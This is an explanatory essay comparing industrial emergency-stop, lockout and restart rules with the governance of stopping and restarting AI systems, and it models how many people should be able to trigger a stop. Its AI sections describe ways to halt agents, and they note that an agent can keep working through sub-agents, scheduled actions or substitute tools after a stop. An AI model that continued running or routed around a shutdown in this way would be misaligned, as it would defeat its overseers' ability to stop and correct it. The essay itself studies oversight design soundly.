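# "Anyone may stop, few may restart" as a rule for shutting down AI systems

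## What the rule says and the choices it leaves open

A worker on a packaging line sees a colleague's sleeve go into the rollers of a conveyor. She isn't in charge of the conveyor, but she presses the red button on the frame to stop the belt without asking permission. On many sites, a supervisor or trained technician decides when to restart it, after checking the rollers and the colleague's arm.

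The rule "anyone may stop, few may restart" separates two permissions that usually go together, since with most devices whoever can switch the device off can also switch it on. An *open stop* is one that anyone present, or anyone in a large group, may trigger without permission. *Restart authority* is the right to decide that a stopped system may run again. The argument for treating them differently is that an unnecessary stop does less harm than a late stop or a premature restart. If a factory's conveyor belt stops for no reason, the factory loses a few minutes of packing, but if the belt stops too late or restarts with a worker's arm still in it, the worker could be badly injured.

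It is much less clear whether the same reasoning applies to AI systems, but the EU AI Act already requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk ones "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The legal scholar Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and on what conditions operation may resume. Site rules and long habit have settled these questions for the packaging line.

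### What the standard asks of the button

An *emergency stop* is a control that lets one human action halt a machine and override its other functions. *Safety of machinery* (2015), standard 13850 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the requirements for it. The standard covers nearly all machines, with exceptions for hand-held ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

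A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which on any ordinary reading rules out requiring a password or a second person's confirmation. The stop must be available and operational at all times, so the button must work even during a test cycle. It must take priority over every other function in every operating mode, but it may not impair other protective functions. ISO gives the examples of releasing trapped people and suppressing fire.

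Designers must also build the stop so that a decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects", which matters a good deal for the comparison with AI. Hazardous movements have to cease in an appropriate manner, without creating new hazards and without any further intervention. The worker at the conveyor need not ask whether halting the belt will drop a load on someone, because the designers had to consider that beforehand. Their advance work makes it reasonable to let a stranger press the button.

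ISO's definition does not mention rank or training. Whether anyone can stop a machine depends instead on where designers put the button and what the site tells its workers about using it. The EU Machinery Regulation addresses part of this by requiring emergency stops that people can see clearly and reach quickly. To a limited extent, it also makes machines easier to stop than to start. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Stop controls must also take priority over start controls.

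Although anyone may press the stop button, ISO's terms include a protective shroud, a mechanical guard that makes it harder to press by accident. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop holds until a person deliberately releases it (the *reset*). The reset makes a restart possible but does not trigger one.

The *scope of a stop* is how much it halts. ISO's default is that each button stops the whole machine. It allows an exception where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or "unnecessarily affect production". The designer considers these effects when deciding what each button stops, so the operator does not have to weigh them when deciding whether to press it.

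### How a machine comes to rest

Stops also differ in what happens to the power. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1 uses the power to brake the machine under control, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under control and leaves the power on.

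In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as possible and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stops moving. *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an industrial robot controller on which the motors brake the arm for about one second before the power goes off.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is unsuitable in dangerous situations because the drives stay powered. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the manufacturer wenglor, limits it to changes of operating mode.

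The fastest stop is not always the safest. Perez explains that the running process in a chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. United States federal law accordingly assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" rather than to anyone nearby.

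### Four arrangements

The chemical plant has a *restricted stop*, which only named people, or several people agreeing, may trigger. A stop with a *threshold* of k of n takes effect when k of the n people or sensors entitled to trigger it agree. In an open stop, k is one and n is large.

Since the stop and the restart can each be open or restricted, there are four arrangements, of which the rule picks out one.

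| | Restricted restart | Open restart |
|---|---|---|
| **Open stop** | A factory conveyor: any worker may halt it, and a supervisor decides when it runs again. | A treadmill in a gym: anyone may press the stop, and anyone may start it again. |
| **Restricted stop** | A train between stations: the driver decides whether to stop and, once the signals allow, when to move off. | A football match: only the referee halts play, but after a foul any player on the fouled side may take a quick free kick. |

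The treadmill doesn't need a guarded restart because the person starting it is normally the person standing on it. The football match is difficult to stop and easy to resume, and it is hard to think of dangerous equipment that should work that way.

"Anyone" is also narrower than it sounds. On a factory floor, it means anyone the site has admitted, which is a few dozen or a few hundred people who can see the machine and will have to face their colleagues after stopping it. In a station, anyone who walks in can stop an escalator. For an AI service with users on several continents, it is not obvious who would count as "present". Choosing between an open and a restricted rule therefore means deciding how many people can stop the system, and which people.

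### Unwanted stops and missed stops

An *unwanted stop* is a stop that was not needed, whether someone triggered it by mistake or out of malice. A *missed stop* is a dangerous situation in which nobody who could have stopped the system did so in time. Both can happen with the escalator button because, as Perez notes, people may see the hazard and fail to press the button, or may press it without cause. An unwanted stop can injure riders as well as delay them, because the steps halt abruptly.

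Trained people also fail to stop when they should. Restricting the stop to people with expertise did not help at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, where operators misread alarms in the control room as a long-standing problem with condensate. A release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers.

A stop is unwanted if it wasn't needed, even if the person who made it wasn't at fault. If the worker at the conveyor mistakes a loose glove for a hand, her stop is unwanted, although most supervisors would be glad she made it. It can also be hard to establish afterwards whether a stop was needed, because a timely stop prevents the accident that would have proved it right. A sleeve caught in the rollers can be inspected, but an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps) may leave only a log of steps that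 each looked sensible.

Perez offers some evidence on how often harmful AI goes unstopped. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. No stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Not all of these were missed stops, since sometimes nobody was in a position to act. A collection of harms also tends to leave out cases that someone stopped early, so the figure is a poor guide to how often stopping works. More usefully, Perez identifies what was missing when a stop was possible but did not occur. In cases of informational and economic harm, such as deepfakes and fraud, the missing element was usually clear authority to use an existing means of intervention. In cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, it was usually the technical capacity to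 stop.

Letting more people stop an AI system should make missed stops rarer and unwanted stops more common. The size of these effects depends on who the people are and what they can see.

### What "stop" can mean for an AI system

Stopping an AI system can mean any of several acts, which differ enormously in scope. A conveyor is simpler because it has only one belt, and everybody can see whether it is moving.

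The narrowest stop ends a single session, meaning one agent's run at one task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with stopping agents under test, points out that work can continue after the agent that began it has stopped, because a second agent may have taken over part of the task, an action may be scheduled for later, or a program the agent started may still be running. Stopping all of this work therefore requires a controller with reliable records that the agents cannot alter. The controller uses these records to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If the records have gaps, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks as well.

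An operator can also revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services. This works because a model that "sends an email" only produces a request, which a separate program with access to the account carries out. Perez observes that without the credential, the action fails whatever the model produces. Revocation can also reach further than ending a session. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents to which the agent has passed work.

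A stop can also mean halting a training run, when the model may not have any users yet. The developer loses time and computing power, but the halt doesn't interrupt any customer's work. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering the training run, the model and every derivative under their control.

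At the far end of the scale, a company can withdraw a model from its users. On June 12, 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, a far broader stop than the order required. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order.

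Perez counts at least six sites at which someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different firms typically control these sites, and activity can continue at one after a halt at another. An agent that loses one tool may substitute another, and its program may start again on a different server. Cutting the power may corrupt logs that investigators need. A halt at any of these sites does not recall messages already sent or reverse payments already made. Someone can also ask the agent to stop, but the agent may then need to verify who sent the request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) includes this step in its tests.

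The stop categories for machines have loose counterparts for AI agents. Killing an agent's program mid-task resembles category 0, letting it finish a database entry before its access ends resembles category 1, and pausing it with its credentials intact resembles category 2. But a machine's designers know what a stopped machine looks like. The EU AI Act calls for a system to "come to a halt in a safe state" without defining that state, and an immediate halt may not be safe when an agent is halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another.

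The requirement that nobody should have to think about consequences before pressing the stop button is harder to meet for an AI system than for a packing conveyor. The conveyor's designers made stopping safe, and little is lost when packing stops. An AI system may be answering calls for a hospital or supporting services that other firms depend on. S.B. 1047 directed developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible advice, but it calls for the kind of deliberation that ISO's designers try to spare the person at the button.

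Does "anyone may stop, few may restart" suit AI systems when an unwanted stop would do significant harm? And when is it better to restrict who may stop a system, given that each person excluded is one fewer who might notice a danger and act?

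## How a restart is held back

When the worker at the conveyor presses the red button, it latches, so it stays in after she takes her hand away. Someone then inspects the machine to find out why she pressed it, and someone releases the button with a deliberate twist or pull. Only then can someone start the belt, using a separate command. One hurried person can do all of this in ten seconds, including the inspection, so it matters what enforces each step.

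### From pressed button to running belt

Clause 4.1.1.2 of ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, sets out most of the restart sequence. Until someone resets the stop, no start command may take effect on anything it has halted, so a colleague who presses "start" at the far end of the production line gets no response. To reset the stop, a person disengages the stop button itself. The standard's second edition made the manual reset and the mechanical latch compulsory (ISO, 2006).

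Keeping the reset separate from the start prevents accidental starts. If releasing the button also started the belt, a person who only wanted to check whether the button had jammed could start the rollers while someone's hand was in them.

The inspection has much weaker backing. Clause 4.1.4, as quoted by the industrial switch maker IDEC, requires the machine's instructions for use to tell users to inspect the machinery for the reason for the stop before they disengage the button. But a worker can twist the button out without inspecting anything, and the machine will accept the next start command just as it would after an inspection.

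Many stops are automatic. A light curtain or a gate switch can halt a robot when someone walks into its area, and another standard, ISO 13849-1, covers the reset after that kind of stop. *Manual reset function* is a transcript of the reset clause from an edition that ISO replaced in 2023. Under that clause, the stop must last until restarting is safe. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must confirm this with a separate reset control, which works only if every safeguard is operative. Here too, starting the machine takes a separate command.

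The reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, not when she presses it. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, calls this a falling edge, meaning that the signal drops from on to off. If someone tapes the button down, the signal stays on and no reset occurs.

The reset control must also sit outside the danger zone, where the operator can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of view, the site needs a special procedure, such as using two reset buttons, one inside the zone and one outside. The operator presses the inner button, walks out and presses the outer one within a limited time. If the inner button is in the right place, she has to walk into the hidden part to press it and will probably notice anyone still there.

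### Who may release the button

None of these clauses restricts the reset to supervisors. ISO 13850 requires an intentional human action but does not specify who must take it.

A key can reserve the restart, since anyone can push the button in but only the keyholder can release it. Clause 4.3.6 of the ISO standard advises against this design. IDEC explains that someone may leave the key in the button, and the next person to strike the button in an emergency may injure a hand on it. ISO still allows the design, but the manufacturer must explain the key in the instructions and warn users to insert it only to release the button. Where the two conflict, ISO puts a stop that people can hit without looking ahead of a reserved restart.

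IDEC adds that ISO 13850 does not require measures to prevent unintended resets, although IDEC considers them a practical danger when several people enter a machine for setup or maintenance. So the emergency-stop standard covers only the first half of "anyone may stop, few may restart". On the packaging line, the site's own rules give the supervisor authority over the restart.

IDEC's alternative, which it sells, is a stop button that accepts padlocks. Each worker presses the button, hangs a personal lock on it and keeps the key. For maintenance work in the United States, these buttons would not be enough by themselves, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, does not count push buttons as devices that isolate a machine from its energy source. ISO likewise says that an emergency stop does not qualify as a measure against unexpected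 start-up, such as when a mechanic is inside the machine.

### A lock for each worker

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147) restricts restarting machines during servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start could hurt someone. Servicing includes clearing a jam. The regulation does not cover normal production unless workers have to bypass a guard or put part of their body where the machine does its work.

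Under the rule, workers shut the machine down in an orderly way, cut off its energy with isolating devices such as a disconnect switch or a valve, and lock each device in the off position. They then release any stored energy, such as pressure in a cylinder, and check that the machine is de-energized before they begin work. Each lock must identify the employee who applied it and be strong enough that forcing it off would take something like bolt cutters.

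Before the locks come off, an authorized employee (someone who locks out machines to service them) checks that the machine is intact, that no stray items remain and that everybody is clear. Normally, only the person who applied a lock then removes it. The people who work with the machine must be told that the locks are off before anyone starts it.

Suppose two mechanics, Ade and Bruna, are repairing a machine that stacks boxes on pallets. They open its disconnect switch, clamp it with a hasp that takes several padlocks, and each attach one. Bruna finishes first, removes her lock and goes to the control panel. Ade is still inside, behind the lifting frame, where she can't see him. His padlock holds the switch open, so the machine has no power whatever she presses. After he comes out and removes his lock, they make their checks and tell the operators. Then they can turn the power back on.

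If they had relied only on the stop button, Bruna could have looked over the machine, concluded in good faith that Ade had left by the other side, and released the button. An inspector can miss someone who is out of view. The lock prevents a restart even if everyone outside is wrong about who is inside.

Either mechanic could have stopped the machine alone, but starting it takes both of them. "Few may restart" is therefore a slightly misleading description of lockout, because everyone exposed to the machine must agree to the restart, whether that is two people or twenty. Even the most junior mechanic inside can prevent a restart, and the plant manager outside normally can't overrule him. The rule does not specify who presses "start" once the last lock is off.

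If Ade drives home with his key, the employer may have his lock removed, but only under a procedure that it has documented and trained people for in advance, and that it can show to be as safe as Ade removing the lock himself. The employer must verify that Ade is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to tell him that his lock is gone, and ensure that he knows before he resumes work there. Otherwise he might climb back in the next morning, believing that his padlock still held the power off.

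The employer has to inform Ade, but it may run the machine without his agreement once it has established that he isn't inside. His agreement matters only because he might be inside, so his personal lock doesn't entitle him to block a restart because he doubts the repair.

Larger jobs use group lockout. One authorized employee has primary responsibility for a set number of workers and needs a way to tell which of them are still exposed. If several crews are involved, one person coordinates them all. Each worker still attaches a personal lock, often to a box that holds the keys to the machine's locks. The box can't be opened until every worker has removed their lock. In shipyards, a coordinator also keeps a continuous log of who applied and removed each lock and when, according to the federal rule as reproduced by FindLaw.

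The employer's procedures must ensure there is no gap in protection when shifts change. If Ade's replacement hangs his own lock before Ade removes his, the machine stays locked throughout.

When an isolating device cannot be locked, OSHA allows a warning tag instead, but cautions that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". A message asking colleagues not to restart an AI agent is like a tag, while withdrawing the credentials the agent needs and giving someone else the power to restore them is closer to a lock.

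The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make isolators lockable if reconnecting the power could endanger people. Isolators must also be lockable if an operator cannot check, from every point they have access to, that the power is still off. Other rules determine whose lock is used.

### After a reactor trip

Personal locks work because the people in danger are inside the machine and know it. The people endangered by a nuclear reactor may live miles away and can't put their own locks on it, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) centered its restart guidelines on finding the cause of the shutdown.

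A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown, which the protection system triggers automatically or an operator triggers by hand. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* describes two trips at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 22, 1983, a low water level in a steam generator produced an automatic trip signal, and the operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. Three days later, as the plant was starting up again, there was another automatic trip signal, but both circuit breakers that should have shut down the reactor failed to open. The operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. The NRC traced the failure to a sticking part in the breakers.

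The first trip is the more instructive of the two. The reactor stopped, so a check of only whether it had stopped would have found no problem. But when a manual and an automatic trip happen at nearly the same time, the manual one can hide a fault in the automatic one. Only a detailed record of the sequence can show which one opened the breakers.

In July 1983, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* asked plants for a review programme to ensure that the causes of unscheduled shutdowns, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". ("ATWS" refers to a reactor that fails to shut down automatically when it should.) ISO 13850's inspection clause doesn't require a check of how the safety equipment responded, so the worker who looks for a glove in the rollers doesn't have to establish whether the belt stopped as quickly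 as designed. The plants also had to be able to record and recall the data needed for a diagnosis, according to NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Power Plant*.

The safety evaluation lists what a plant should establish before anyone authorizes a restart:

- The review team has determined the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events.
- The plant has taken near-term corrective action.
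- The team's analysis shows that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits.
- The review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that recurs far more often than expected.

Two people conduct the review. The leader is a member of plant management, at shift supervisor level or above, who holds or has held a senior operator's licence. The second is an engineer trained in how reactors behave during sudden changes. If they do not both agree, the reactor stays shut down until a review committee has examined the trip. The committee also reviews the trip when the plant cannot meet one of the criteria, so an unexplained trip leads to closer review but does not rule out a restart.

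The final authority to restart can still rest inside the company. At Salem, the Operations Manager held it, and the NRC accepted this. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the person deciding has a reason to hurry. To offset this, Salem had a separate department review every trip independently.

The NRC's letter was also weaker than its wording suggests. Legally, it was a request for information, due under oath within 120 days, and an operator could decline to implement an item if it gave a safety reason. A petitioner named Doherty later asked for a formal rule against restarting a reactor before the cause of a trip was known. Public Service Company of Colorado (1986), a utility, opposed the petition, arguing that the NRC and the plants had already done enough.

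For more serious shutdowns, over safety or management problems, the NRC itself decided when a plant could restart. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It found that the NRC's restart decisions appeared reasonable but that the agency needed criteria for making them. Six years after Salem, the NRC had more explicit criteria for restart decisions made by plants than for its own.

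### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after a Lion Air flight crashed the previous October and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10. According to *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the FAA notice that lifted the grounding, the agency considered information "indicating the possibility of a shared cause" enough to ground the fleet. The law allows such an order to take effect immediately but requires the agency to begin a proceeding on the emergency at once.

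The FAA took 20 months to let the Boeing 737 Max fly again. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls this the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. By then the FAA had determined that the crashes had a common cause and that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows where much of the time went. The FAA worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels to identify seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes. Boeing submitted a new software design that used both flight control computers at once, and tests of how it behaved under failures ran until August 2020. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests. The FAA audited Boeing's software development twice and flew certification tests in the summer of 2020. A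 board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the changes, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe joined the FAA in assessing the pilot training. In September the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, took the new training and flew the aircraft for two hours.

The order of November 18, 2020, approved the Boeing 737 MAX's revised design, but each aircraft had to qualify separately before it could fly. FAA (2020) required operators of existing US aircraft to install new flight control and display software, revise the crew procedures, reroute wiring, test the sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and make an operational readiness flight before returning the aircraft to service. Pilots also needed new training. For aircraft built during the grounding, the FAA issued the airworthiness certificates itself and inspected each aircraft in person.

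Other regulators could decide for themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency declined to adopt the FAA's directive and proposed its own (EASA, 2020). As with Ade's padlock, one regulator's release did not remove another's hold, although here each hold applied only in that regulator's territory rather than to the whole machine.

Airlines and the public could comment on the proposed directive, but passengers could not block the aircraft's return to service. Dickson expressed complete confidence in the aircraft. According to Flying, an aviation magazine, relatives of the victims and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader remained critical of the review and alleged that the FAA was too close to Boeing. An agency may find it awkward to judge how badly it erred in approving a design, which is presumably why the FAA brought in outside experts. The critics' complaint suggests that people accept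 evidence of a repair only as far as they trust whoever assesses it.

### Inspection, consent and evidence of repair

These arrangements would require quite different steps before the conveyor that caught the sleeve could restart. Under the emergency-stop standard, someone looks at the rollers, finds the sleeve and frees it, and the belt can run within minutes. If a mechanic has to reach into the rollers, lockout also keeps the belt off until she removes her own lock. A review like the one at Salem would examine why a sleeve could reach the rollers, whether anyone had fixed that, and whether the belt had stopped as fast as it should. If the regulator treated the conveyor as the FAA treated the 737 MAX, every conveyor of that model would stay shut down until the manufacturer had redesigned the guard and an outside body had approved it.

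Each check can miss what another would catch, so a more demanding check is not always safer. The two mechanics can both be clear while the machine still has a fault that will injure the next operator. A redesigned guard, even if fully documented, does not protect someone who is still behind it when the belt starts. Lockout addresses the danger of the restart itself, and the Salem review addresses a recurrence of what caused the stop, so a site may need both.

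The checks delay a restart by different amounts. An inspection takes minutes, while a lock keeps the machine off until the slowest mechanic has finished. Showing that the fault has been repaired can take any length of time, because it depends on how hard the cause is to find. If the stop was unwanted, most of the loss may come from this wait, and a person who expects a long one may hesitate to press the button.

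For AI systems, the personal lock is the hardest of these checks to copy, because nobody is physically inside the system and the people an AI agent could harm may not know that it exists. Inspection is difficult too, since an inspector may not be able to tell from a log of sensible-looking steps why someone stopped the agent. Evidence of repair is the easiest check to copy. The grounding of a whole aircraft type is a close parallel in one respect, because the FAA had to determine that a fault in two aircraft was likely to occur in others of the same design. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they all share any fault in the model itself, though a fault in one customer's tools or settings may not affect the others.

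Anthropic followed this pattern when it brought back its withdrawn models in the summer of 2026. Perez describes their return as sequenced and conditional on evidence. But he found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully sets out when a stopped system may resume.

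## How the number of people who can stop changes the errors

Each additional person who may press the red button raises the chance that someone will stop the belt in time to save a colleague's arm, but also the chance that someone will stop it needlessly over a loose glove. If people make mistakes independently of one another, we can calculate how fast both chances grow with the size of the group. Their mistakes often aren't independent, but the independent case is the easiest to work through.

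### One press or two

Let *p* be the chance that a given worker triggers an unwanted stop in a given month. She gets through the month without one with probability 1 − p. If n workers may stop the belt, they all get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unwanted stop is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now let *m* be the chance that someone present at a real emergency fails to press the button, because she doesn't notice, misreads what she sees or doesn't dare. The belt keeps running only if every witness fails. With n witnesses, the chance of a missed stop is

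mⁿ

The number of people to count, n, is usually different for mistaken stops and missed emergencies. Anyone with access can stop the system by mistake on any day, but only the people nearby can respond to an emergency.

Suppose the belt stops only if two people press. An unwanted stop then takes two mistakes. Exactly one person errs with probability n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, since it could be any of the n, and subtracting this as well leaves

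1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A missed stop now happens if nobody acts or if only one person does:

mⁿ + n·(1 − m)·mⁿ⁻¹

In a hypothetical factory, 200 people can reach the stop button, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per month of pressing it wrongly. When an emergency happens, 20 people see it, and each has a 90 percent chance of failing to act.

| Presses needed | Chance of an unwanted stop in a month | Chance of missing an emergency |
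|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68% |

Requiring a second press cuts unwanted stops to about a tenth and roughly triples missed stops. The 1.7 percent figure for unwanted stops under the two-press rule is too high, because it counts any two mistaken presses in the same month as agreement. If the presses had to come within a minute of each other, there would be almost no unwanted stops, but in an emergency the second witness would have only that minute to press.

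The factory could instead keep the one-press rule and let fewer people press. If it authorizes 50 of the 200 people, including 5 of the 20 witnesses, unwanted stops fall to 4.9 percent and missed emergencies rise to 59 percent. Both figures are worse than under the rule that lets everyone press but requires two presses. The short list makes sense only if the people on it are better at the job. To match the two-press rule on missed emergencies, each of the five witnesses would have to miss an emergency less than 83 percent of the time, instead of 90 percent.

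### When a stop is worth its cost

Which arrangement is better depends on these percentages and on how much harm each error does, since a missed stop and an unwanted one aren't equally harmful. Let U be the harm from an unwanted stop and M the harm from a missed one. A needed stop also halts production, so M should include only the harm that a timely stop would have avoided.

A worker who thinks there is danger with probability *d* can compare the two mistakes. If she stops the belt, she expects to waste (1 − d)·U. If she lets it run, she expects to cause d·M of avoidable harm. Stopping is the better choice when d·M is larger than (1 − d)·U, which rearranges to

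d > U / (U + M)

Doctors use the same rule. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease treatment makes no difference on average. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives this probability as l / (l + b), where l is what a healthy patient loses from treatment and b is what a sick one gains. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung. Similarly, a worker may stop a conveyor when danger is not very probable, as long as stopping it does little harm.

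The cost of an unwanted stop, U, depends on how long the restart takes. In the invented factory, suppose each unwanted stop has a fixed cost of 5,000, each hour of downtime costs 10,000, and a missed emergency costs 10 million. If the belt can run again after 30 minutes, U is 10,000 and the break-even probability of an emergency is 0.1 percent. If the restart takes 72 hours, U is 725,000 and the break-even probability is 6.8 percent.

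A worker who puts the chance of danger at 2 percent should therefore stop the belt under the first restart rule and let it run under the second. The rollers are just as dangerous in both cases, and the rules differ only in the paperwork, inspections or wait for a supervisor that a restart requires.

So a slow restart discourages stopping, even among people who reason perfectly and care only about total losses. It also makes the earlier value of m too optimistic. If the longer wait raises each witness's chance of holding back from 90 to 95 percent, the 20 witnesses together miss 36 percent of emergencies instead of 12. A site that adds checks before restarting to improve safety can lose some of that safety because people become less willing to press the stop button. The checks may still be worth having, since a premature restart can also injure someone, but their benefit has to be weighed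 against the stops that people no longer make.

The rule also assumes that the worker's U and M match the site's. If her manager will blame her for lost production but nobody will blame her for keeping quiet, her own U is larger and her own M smaller, so she will wait for stronger evidence than the site's U and M would require.

### How many should have to agree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme kinds of organization that face a closely related problem in economics. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it. In a *hierarchy*, each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved, and a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. Polyarchies accept more good projects than hierarchies do, but also more bad ones.

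If the "project" is stopping a machine, a rule that lets any worker stop it is a polyarchy. A worker who must persuade her foreman, who must then persuade the plant manager, is in a three-level hierarchy. The hierarchy also delays the stop, because its members decide one after another while the machine is still running.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, filled in the cases between the extremes. If each of n members approves a given kind of project with probability p, at least k of them approve it with probability

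h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. With k set to one, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The general formula makes it possible to look for the best k, the threshold in a k-of-n stop.

The best k depends on how the members err and on the stakes. It is low when people rarely approve a bad project but often reject a good one, as in a factory where workers seldom press wrongly and usually fail to press at all. If wrong approvals are negligible, requiring more than one approval only does harm. Sah and Stiglitz express the stakes as a ratio, which for stops is the probability of no danger times U, divided by the probability of danger times M. The ratio equals one at the break-even point, where the probability of danger is U / (U + M). If people are also equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best.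 A lower ratio, combined with members who err mostly by failing to approve, favours requiring fewer than a majority.

The restart delay enters this ratio through U, so it can change how many people should have to agree. Suppose the invented factory has one emergency every ten years. Multiplying each chance of error by its cost, and counting at most one unwanted stop a month, gives these expected monthly losses:

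| Presses needed | Restart in 30 minutes | Restart in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,900 | 141,600 |
| 2 | 32,800 | 45,300 |
| 3 | 56,400 | 57,200 |

With the quick restart, the open stop leads to by far the smallest losses. With the slow one, requiring two presses leads to less than a third of the losses that requiring one does. Requiring two becomes better once a restart takes more than about 13 hours. The exact figure means little because every input is made up, but longer downtime after a stop should generally strengthen the case for asking a second person first.

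The case for requiring more than one person to press stop gets stronger as more people have access. Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the number rises more slowly than the membership. A single press might be enough in a packaging hall with 200 workers but a poor rule for an online service that a million people can reach.

Their model simplifies a good deal by assuming that every member judges every case and that the decision rule doesn't change a member's error rates. In real groups, a person who knows that a second press is necessary may press more readily, because her mistake alone will do nothing. Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 analysis allowed for this by giving each member a noisy impression of a project's value and a cutoff for approving it. A stricter cutoff reduces both bad and good approvals. A threshold of two with eager members could then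 resemble a threshold of one with cautious members.

### One person halting a shared project

In the factory example, p was a given number. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains where such a number might come from when everyone means well. Its main case is a group in which any member can launch a project alone. Each member estimates the project's value with some random error and launches it if the estimate is positive. Whether a bad project goes ahead therefore depends on the most optimistic member, who tends to be more optimistic in a larger group, a problem called the *unilateralist's curse*.

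The curse also applies in reverse, when any member of a group can spoil a shared project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Letting anyone stop a system gives everyone the same power as the giantess, although a stop is easier to reverse, since a stopped conveyor can be restarted.

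Suppose that continuing a project is worth +1, and that each member's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each member will wrongly judge the project harmful about 16 percent of the time. If any member can halt it, the chance that somebody does is 29 percent with two members, about 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten, even though none of them is biased or selfish. Projects of small positive value are the most likely to be wrongly halted, because a modest error is enough to make them look harmful.

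Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member act less readily as the group grows. A member who is about to halt the project should consider that her decision matters only if nobody else has already halted it, in which case she is the most pessimistic person in the group. In their example, where both the possible values and the errors follow a normal distribution, each of two members should wait until her estimate is 0.54 units past the point of indifference, and each of four members should wait until hers is one unit past.

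The worker at the conveyor could apply the same reasoning. Suppose she puts the chance of danger at 20 percent, then notices that 19 colleagues have seen what she has seen and haven't pressed. Each of them would have had a 10 percent chance of pressing in a real emergency, so if there is danger, the chance that none of them would press is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent. If there is no danger, it is almost certain that none would. Her estimate should therefore fall to about 3 percent, which is still ample reason to stop the belt if restarting takes 30 minutes, but not if it takes 72 hours.

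This reasoning holds only if her colleagues have seen the same thing. If she is standing beside the rollers and they are across the hall, she can't infer anything about the sleeve from their inaction. A main reason for giving everyone the button is that one person may see what nobody else can. Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves this out because all its members judge the same question with equally good information. The more that noticing an emergency depends on where someone is standing, the less she should defer to the others.

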